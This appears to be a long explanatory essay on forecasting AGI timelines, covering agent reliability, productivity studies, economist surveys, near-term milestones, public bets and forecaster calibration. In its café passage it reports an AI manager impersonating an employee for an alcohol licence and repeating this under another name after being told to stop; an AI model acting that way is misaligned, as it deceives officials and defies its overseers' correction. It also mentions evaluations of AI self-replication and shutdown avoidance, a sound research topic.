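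The same arithmetic can make progress look sudden. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change scores on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing 100 steps in a row from 37% to 90%. Wiblin thinks something like this happened in late 2025, when coding agents that many programmers had found too unreliable became good enough to work on a project alone.

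AI errors aren't independent. Wiblin passes on a rule of thumb from METR about tasks where an AI has a 50% success rate: it succeeds always at a third of them, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest. If errors were independent, five attempts at each task would raise the success rate to 97%, provided someone could recognise a correct answer. Under METR's rule, assuming a 50% chance per attempt on the middle third, five attempts raise it to only 66%, and unlimited attempts to 67%. A company would still need people, or a better model, for the remaining third.

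### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI has tracked how its agents do on tasks from its own research. It published the results on November 18 in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often the agents finished without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
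|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates fell less on the longer tasks than the simple calculation implies. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. October's 46% on the shorter tasks would then imply about 21% on the longer ones, and March's 23% would imply about 5%. The actual rates on the longer tasks were 35% and 13%.

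One explanation is that the agents recover from many of their mistakes. Another is that they fail mainly at certain kinds of task, regardless of length. OpenAI's breakdown gives the second explanation some support, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they think an agent can manage it, which would make the longer tasks look easier than they are.

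By the same estimates, the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter tasks in October and nearly two thirds of the longer ones. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

An agent can finish a task without saving anyone time, because people have to write its instructions and check its work. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI.

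METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and they recorded how long it took. The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. (These results are the source of the low estimates of coding uplift that the AI Futures Project considered.)

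METR thinks the real benefit is probably larger, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that would forbid it for half their tasks. Of those who did join, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving a few tasks out of a study can change its result a lot. Suppose a programmer has eight five-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and one 20-hour task that it shortens to two hours. AI cuts her total from 60 hours to 40, a saving of a third. If she keeps the long task out of the study, the measured saving is 5%.

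The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate how much the selection matters. AI sped up work by about 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. Even under assumptions chosen to favor a large effect, the estimate was only about 20%. This is some evidence that the selection isn't hiding a huge benefit, but the data can't show much about the programmers who never signed up.

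Time saved is also an imperfect measure of value, since people using AI may take on projects they would otherwise have skipped. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence and says their main flaw is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

### Clean work and messy work

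Clean work has a clear goal and quick feedback. Companies can train AI to do it by letting a model make many attempts, checking them automatically and reinforcing whatever worked. Import AI (2026) describes an especially clean example, Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which an AI must rebuild a program using only its inputs and outputs. The AI can always check its version against the original.

Running a business is messy. The manager has to decide what to pay attention to in the first place, and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right, or never learn. Wiblin considers AI's continued weakness at such work perhaps the only major evidence this year for later AGI. He collected the best tests he could find, with results as of about July:

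| Test | What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | AI graders prefer the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000 |
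| AA-Briefcase | A month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files | Fable completes everything in a task about 3% of the time |
| AI Village | Real projects, such as fundraising and organising events | Raised $2,000 for charity; 23 people came to an event in a park |
| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | Manages a real café with two human baristas | Sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
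| Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco | Manages a real shop | Bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

GDPval's results are the most impressive of these, but its tasks are the least like a whole job. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. Some of the improvement since then may come from switching from human graders to AI graders. GDPval gives the AI a well-defined task, whereas professionals often have to work out what the task is.

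Running the café is closer to a real job. Its AI manager, Mona, arranged the electricity and broadband, applied to the police for outdoor seating and usually ordered enough food. But it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. The café's financial losses are harder to interpret than these mistakes, because most new cafés run by people also fail and there was no matching café with a human manager.

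Wiblin says AI has gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at messy work. He doesn't know whether the gap between its performance on messy and clean work is narrowing or widening, and he lists the nature of this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

The gap is hard to measure because the two kinds of test have no common unit. A tenfold rise in vending-machine profits could be a bigger or smaller improvement than the jump on GDPval. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If so, there may be no clear answer to which kind of work AI is getting better at faster. Asking when AI will reach a fixed human standard avoids this problem. Wiblin, for example, says he would change his view a lot if Andon Labs' shops became profitable and competed successfully with human managers.

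Much also depends on how far training on clean work improves AI's performance on messy work. More of the same training could produce a competent manager if it helps a lot, but if it helps only a little, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre manager for years. Wiblin thinks outsiders have very little evidence either way. He was already assuming in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, so by his reasoning the autumn's proofs don't settle the question.

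### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the progress of a technology into invention, innovation (turning inventions into products), adoption by people and firms, and diffusion, in which organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of it. They think the early stages need feedback from the later ones, so a slow stage holds up all the others. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed account of their argument, illustrates this with chess and driving. The AI system AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. The work behind Waymo's driverless cars goes back about 20 years, and it has been slow because the company has to test each version on real roads.

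Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high test scores show AI can do the job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they argue that the exam emphasises memorised knowledge, a strength of language models, over the skills lawyers use in practice. AI can also perform much worse in real use than in testing. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

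They also think people confuse how many people use AI with how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. AI also can't easily learn some of what it would need to know. Companies keep trade secrets, employees know things nobody has written down, and finding out how a drug or an economic policy works may require experiments on people, which society has good reason not to rush.

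The main reply is that sufficiently general AI would shorten most of these steps. Firms had to reorganise around earlier technologies, but a flexible enough AI could adapt to the job as it is, much as a new employee does. It could learn unwritten customs by asking colleagues and write the software that connects it to a company's records. Cautious firms might hesitate, but they could lose business to competitors that didn't. Some delays would remain, such as drug trials that have to follow patients for five years.

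This reply assumes that developers can build such an AI without first going through decades of slow deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. If developers can do so, slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy but not AGI itself, at least under definitions that require only capability; otherwise, it would delay both.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

Economists have their own version of this dispute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios, similar to LEAP's, for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

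- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave these three scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029, or by 3.3% in the rapid scenario. For 2045 to 2049, the economists' forecast in the rapid scenario was still only 3.5%, compared with 5.3% for the AI experts.

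Economists most often attributed such modest growth to slow and uneven adoption, like that of electricity, cars and personal computers. They expected the share of work hours assisted by generative AI to rise from about 3% in 2024 to 10% in 2030, or to 24% in the rapid scenario.

Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. To see how one could test this, imagine two economists, Clara and Dev, who forecast growth of 2.2% and 3%. They could have reached those numbers in either of two ways:

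| What they disagree about | Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI | Growth with rapid AI | Growth without it | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Clara | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| AI capability | Dev | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| AI's effects | Clara | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| AI's effects | Dev | 20% | 7% | 2% | 3% |

If Clara and Dev disagree only about capability, they would both forecast 4% once they learned that rapid AI had arrived. If they disagree only about effects, the same news would widen the gap between their forecasts from 0.8 to 4 percentage points.

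Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Karger and colleagues therefore fitted a range of outcomes to each economist's forecasts, merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and split the total variance (a measure of spread) into four parts. For growth in 2030, the shares were:

- 78.7% from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario
- 4.9% from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen
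- 16.1% from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario
- 0.3% from disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are

Disagreement between economists makes up only 16.4% of the spread, and nearly all of it concerns AI's effects rather than its capabilities. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, at least about the people they surveyed.

But disagreement about capability can shift growth forecasts only as much as people think capability affects growth, and the median economist expects even rapid AI to raise growth by less than a percentage point. Suppose Clara and Dev agreed instead that rapid AI would bring 30% growth, a figure from the more radical literature. If they still gave rapid AI 10% and 50% chances, their overall growth forecasts would be 4.8% and 16%. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth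 but wrong about most economists.

The scenarios also stop at 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045 will give different growth forecasts for 2050, and this method counts that as disagreement about AI's economic effects. The method may miss much of what divides people with different AGI timelines.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may picture different AI systems when they read the same scenario, though they think, based on the written explanations, that this had a limited effect. Their sample may leave out the people in the AI industry with the most extreme views, and only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey.

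An economist who forecasts ordinary growth doesn't necessarily expect slow AI progress. When LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the original survey. But the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys.

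## Near-term milestones and bets that can tell the views apart

When a new AI result appears, forecasters with conflicting AGI timelines may both say they expected it. If both did, the result gives almost no reason to prefer either forecaster. A result supports one view over the other to the extent that it was more likely under that view.

### Why a milestone that both sides expect settles nothing

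Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the event = odds before × (chance of the event on the fast view ÷ chance of the event on the slow view)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an onlooker gives the two views even odds, and the event is AI passing some test by the end of 2027. If the chance of a pass is 90% on the fast view and 80% on the slow view, the ratio is 1.125, and a pass moves the onlooker only from 50–50 to 53–47 in favor of the fast view. If the chances are 60% and 10%, the ratio is 6, and a pass moves the onlooker to 86–14.

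A failure would also be evidence. In the 90/80 case, it would move the onlooker to 33–67, but failure is unlikely under both views. Weighting both outcomes by their probability, someone who starts at even odds should expect to move by half the difference between the two predictions, which is 5 percentage points in the 90/80 case and 25 in the 60/10 case.

Many weak results can add up. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.125 would move the onlooker to 76–24. But AI test scores tend to rise together, so ten benchmark records from one new model count as closer to one independent result than to ten.

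A harder version of the same milestone is often a better test. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of forecasts in five categories, including mathematics and video games. Each category has one task that AI was given about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one given about a 20% chance. If AI does the harder task, that is strong evidence against a forecaster who gave it 2%, but not against one who also gave it 20%. Comparing two views this way therefore requires a second forecaster to put probabilities on the same tasks.

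A useful milestone also needs clear resolution criteria and a date before the decision it is supposed to inform. The economist Bryan Caplan has a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about whether AI will dramatically change the world economy. The bet, which Caplan describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, runs until the end of 2044, too late to help a government decide whether it needs an emergency plan by 2028.

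Early milestones that divide the two sides are hard to find, because most AGI forecasts diverge more the further ahead they go. The joint essay in Asterisk looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none. It ended by calling for metrics that would distinguish the two futures in advance, and said that the two sides were developing some together.

### Methods for finding better questions

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method called double crux. Each person lists claims where being wrong would change their mind about the main dispute. The two then look for a claim on both lists that they disagree about. They discuss that claim instead, and repeat the process until they reach something they can check.

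Kokotajlo and Erdil have already taken the first step by agreeing that their main disagreement is about a software-only intelligence explosion. The next step might be to ask whether much more research labor can keep speeding up progress when computing power is fixed. The method works less well for Scott Alexander's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't share his view that AI's ability to improve itself is a crux.

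Most forecasters wouldn't reverse their view because of one claim, but they might move by 10 or 20 percentage points. Conditional questions can measure that shift. Metaculus lets people forecast "conditional pairs", in which they estimate the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. In its example, forecasters estimate how likely Alphabet, Google's parent company, is to decline, depending on whether Microsoft's Bing gets at least 5% of the search market. Someone who gives the same answer both times thinks Bing's share is irrelevant to Alphabet's prospects.

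*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes how to compare two people's models of the world by asking each many conditional questions about the same final outcome. It also suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a problem and filling in your own probabilities. If the answer is far from your original forecast, you either disagree with the breakdown or haven't thought through your own view.

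Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, and Peter Scoblic have proposed combining forecasting with scenario planning. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, they recommend asking clusters of short-term questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is coming true.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to produce such questions in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, either on its own or given an earlier event, so the answers formed a tree.

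The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's "value of information", meaning how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question about an event that would change the forecast a lot still scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen.

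Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the popular questions weren't very informative. The best of them was worth 0.28% as much as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction, compared with 3.55% for the best interview question. That question was about whether AI systems would restrict people's rights in some country, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

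The method is also expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, each with a conditional pair. Someone could use the method for AGI dates by replacing extinction with a milestone such as one of LEAP's.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

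In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version with people who strongly disagreed. The project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), concerned the risk from AI rather than the arrival date of AGI.

The project had 22 participants. Eleven were "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields). The other eleven were "concerned" experts, mostly recommended by people who worry about AI risk. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. This included reading and writing forecasts as well as discussion. Skeptics and concerned participants met one-on-one every two weeks to summarize each other's views and look for cruxes.

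Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Outside events contributed to even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had come out just before the project, and politicians were starting to pay attention.

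Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two groups changed their views so little, because by the end each could summarize the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best question for bringing the groups' views closer together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

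For a typical pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael, the forecasts of catastrophe were:

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought that evaluators had a 15% chance of finding these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into about 22% and calculated that the question would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. (A simple weighted average of the last two gaps in the table gives 21.7. Their own measure is logarithmic, which may explain the difference.)

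So the best question they found would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place, and a yes would widen the gap. Yael wouldn't expect the answer to narrow it. Weighted by her own 31.5% chance of a yes, the average gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to push their own forecast in a particular direction. The expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's belief that evaluators probably won't find anything.

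The skeptics' low starting point also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later rising above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, adds that people who disagree a lot probably can't find one question that would greatly reduce the disagreement. If there were such a question, they would already disagree less.

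Some popular topics turned out not to matter much. The median participant in each group wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if American economic growth averaged 4% or more until 2030. AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 would surprise both groups, since the skeptics gave it a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but it would do little to settle their disagreement. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics' would barely change.

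For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether superforecasters would come to see a much higher risk, and for the concerned group, whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. That may be reasonable, because experts usually change their minds for a reason. But it would be a poor way to settle the dispute, since the skeptics wouldn't change their own estimates at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

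The 5% figure doesn't apply to AGI timelines. The two groups gave nearly the same median probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, and events before 2030 may reveal little about that. Near-term questions should be more informative about timelines when one forecaster expects AGI by 2028 and the other doesn't, because at least one of them will soon have to change their view.

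### Testing four current candidates

People have different reasons for expecting AGI late. Some think research will run short of computing power, some expect current trends to slow, and some think AI will need years of experience in the real world. A milestone that is strong evidence against one of these reasons may be irrelevant to the others.

**The pace of AI research** is the best test of Erdil's view that hardware will limit an intelligence explosion. The doubling METR found at Anthropic is too small to settle the question. A fivefold speedup without unusual growth in hardware would be much harder to reconcile with a tight limit. Suppose someone who expects an explosion gives such a speedup a 50% chance by the end of 2028, and someone who expects a tight limit gives it 5%. Seeing it by then would multiply the odds of the first view relative to the second by ten.

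The question's resolution criteria would have to specify whose models count and who can see the evidence, since both problems complicated METR's estimate. The answer might also come too late. If progress were five times as fast as before, a government that took three months to respond would miss as much progress as used to take 15 months.

**The share of research tasks that AI does unaided** is easier to track but worse at separating the views. RAND, a policy research organization, recommends in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that decision-makers choose in advance which events would make them reassess. One example is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours. This threshold might be close or years away, depending on whether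 the 50% refers to tasks given to agents or to all research work.

Both views also allow for AI doing a high share of AI research tasks. A commenter on the essay in Asterisk raised the case where AI does 60–70% of these tasks by 2027, but people still have to supply the creative ideas. Someone who expects bottlenecks would say that the remaining 30–40% is the bottleneck, while someone who expects an explosion would say that AI will soon do that part too. It would be better to ask whether AI can choose research projects as well as carry them out.

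**Time horizons** are a good test of whether the trend is about to slow. In the spring, LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success in 2030. Reaching it in 2027 would be strong evidence against the slowdown those experts expected, but very weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that test scores show AI can do the job. RAND's other example of a trigger, AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, has the same limitation.

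**Performance in unfamiliar jobs** is the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AGI needs slow feedback from the real world, an AI that learned mostly in a data center shouldn't be able to quickly match a capable newcomer at a job it never trained for. Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco is close to such a test. But once a test is well known, developers can train for it, so the job is no longer unfamiliar. An independent group could prevent this by choosing the job after the developer has finished the model. It could also give some human managers the same job for comparison.

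A success would be much more informative than a failure. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research first and to overcome many of its other weaknesses soon afterwards. If an AI fails to run a shop in mid-2027, he can say he expected that at this stage. A failure two years after AI had automated AI research would be much harder for him to explain.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends watching several imperfect signals rather than relying on one. The signals work best together if they address different reasons for doubt, since three measures of coding ability, for example, would mostly provide the same information.

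### How a bet can look good to both sides

A bet forces people to agree on resolution criteria and gives them a reason to be honest. Suppose one person gives AGI a 50% chance by some date, and another gives it 20%. The first pays the second $35 now and gets $100 back if AGI arrives in time. The first expects to receive $50 and the second expects to pay out $20, so each expects to gain $15. Both would expect to gain at any price between $20 and $50.

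But money may be worth less to the winner after AGI, who might already be rich because the whole economy is, or might be dead. If each dollar is then worth only a fraction *v* of its value today, the first person's expected payout is worth 50 × *v*, which is more than the price of 35 only if *v* is greater than 70%.

Delaying all payments until the end of the bet can reduce this problem. The first person then risks losing 35 in a world where money has its normal value, for a chance to win 65 in a world where it may not. The bet is worth taking if *v* is greater than about 54%.

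They could also pay in the opposite order. The second person pays 65 now, and the first pays back 100 if AGI has *not* arrived by the deadline. Both still expect to gain 15, ignoring interest, and neither has to pay anything after AGI arrives. But the second person has to trust the first to have the money years later.

### Two public bets

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Benjamin Moll agreed to bet on economic growth, and three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The other bet dates from December 30, 2024. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, describe it in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

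| | Growth bet | Ten-task bet |
|---|---|---|
| Betting on fast progress | William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen | Miles Brundage |
| Betting against it | Benjamin Moll, Andrew Ho | Gary Marcus |
| The fast side wins if | In some quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier | AI can do at least 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 |
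| The fast side stakes | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| The other side stakes | $240,000 | $2,000 |
| Who or what decides | Official statistics, with an arbiter for disputes | A panel of judges chosen by agreement |
| State in December 2026 | Open | Open |

The terms of the growth bet are unusually careful. They compare GDP with its previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't count. The population includes only people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to deposit money in advance.

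The document gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20%, because the stakes are 4 to 1. That is the break-even point only if money is worth as much to the bettors after explosive growth as before. Adjusting for inflation protects the dollar's purchasing power but doesn't stop an extra dollar from mattering less to people who have become much richer. If it mattered half as much, the break-even point would be 33%. Someone who gave explosive growth a 30% chance could then sensibly bet *against* it. (MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might need the money more than ever at that point, or might get it too late.)

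The growth bet is also a poor test of AGI timelines, because someone who expects AGI next year could still take Moll's side. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of only about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030.

A win for MacAskill would be much stronger evidence than a loss. Suppose the growth has a 30% chance on the fast view and a 2% chance on the slow view. If it happens, an onlooker who gave the fast view a 50% chance would raise that to 94%. If it doesn't, they would lower it only to 42%, and they may have to wait until early 2034 to find out.

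The ten-task bet tests something closer to AGI and resolves sooner, but it relies more on judgement. Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. The other six are harder and include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of these six require AI to produce Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help.

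Brundage needs eight, so AI must do at least one of those last three even if it does all the others. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Related forecasts on the same page gave a 90% chance that AI could handle the mathematical proofs before 2030. The Riemann proof, which Claude and Alpöge produced in computer-checkable form, suggests that AI is at least close on that task. But because Alpöge helped to guide the discovery, people could dispute whether it involved "little or no" human help.

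An AI that did seven of the ten tasks would be extraordinary, yet Marcus would still win the bet. Counting the completed tasks at regular intervals would give more information than a single verdict at the end. *2025 in AI predictions* lists an interim forecast Marcus made in 2025, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In September 2026, he was still citing the list of tasks in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* when discussing what people can do that machines struggle with.

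The odds are some evidence of how confident Brundage is, but almost none of how confident Marcus is. If only the money mattered, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning to risk $20,000 for $2,000, while Marcus could accept if he thought his chance of winning was above 9%. Marcus and Brundage later warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charities.

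### What people will bet on

Public bets happen only between people who can agree on terms, and those people may not be the ones whose disagreement matters most. Marcus twice offered to bet Elon Musk $1 million against Musk's predictions of superhuman AI, first for 2025 and then for 2027, and says Musk didn't respond. That is weak evidence about what Musk believes, since $1 million is very little to him and negotiating the terms would take time.

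The essayist Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a bet that the American economy would still be "normal" in February 2029. In a passage quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer argues that economic statistics are objective, while terms like AGI let people change the criteria later. Under the terms in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, on the prediction market Manifold, he would win only if every condition on a list were met, such as unemployment of no more than 18%. Manifold traders put his chance of winning at 61%.

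These criteria are much clearer than "Pulitzer-caliber", but they measure AI progress less directly. If a company automated all of its AI research in 2028 and other employers took a few years to adopt the results, unemployment could be well below 18% in February 2029. DeBoer might then win the bet even though AI had progressed about as fast as Alexander's side expected.

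## What past forecasts show about calibration

The public bets on AI are still open, but researchers have scored many older AI forecasts that have resolved. The scores show fairly clearly who has been right about AI over the past few years. It is less clear whether they help much in judging anyone's AGI date, because skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another.

### Calibration and the Brier score

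Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen.

The Brier score measures overall accuracy. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

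Suppose two forecasters, Emma and Farid, answer the same five invented questions about an AI company:

| Event | Emma | Farid | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It releases a new model by June | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| It cuts its prices by half | 40% | 80% | Yes |
| Its chief executive resigns | 40% | 20% | No |
| A court blocks its new model | 40% | 20% | No |
| A rival buys it | 40% | 20% | No |

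Emma gave each of five events a 40% chance and two happened, so she is perfectly calibrated. But she didn't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and her Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50% (lower is better). Farid is less well calibrated, because everything he gave 80% happened and nothing he gave 20% did. He should have been more confident, but he still scores 0.04 because he could tell which events were likely.

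The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − informativeness + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened. Informativeness is the average squared gap between how often those events happened and the overall frequency, which is 40% here. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both forecasters. Emma's score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and Farid's is 0.04 − 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.04.

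Testing calibration properly takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of 20 independent events, two should happen on average, but there is a 12% chance that none will and a 13% chance that at least four will. A few dozen questions can therefore reveal a large calibration error but not a small one.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

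| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought all four results were unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. On AI, the tournament favors people who expect fast progress.

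Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. One reason is that the experts were also more optimistic about green technology, where progress was disappointing. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. People who work on a technology may tend to expect more of it, which makes them look like better forecasters when it advances quickly.

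Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but their typical member did worse than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

The institute also checked whether people with more accurate short-term forecasts held different views about long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, so short-term accuracy gave no clear indication of which long-term view to trust.

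### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's panelists began forecasting in the summer of 2025, so only their shortest-range questions have answers. Todd, who is on the panel himself, compared several of its forecasts with events in his October 2026 review:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
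| AI time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by May |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Experts: 4% | 5.7% |
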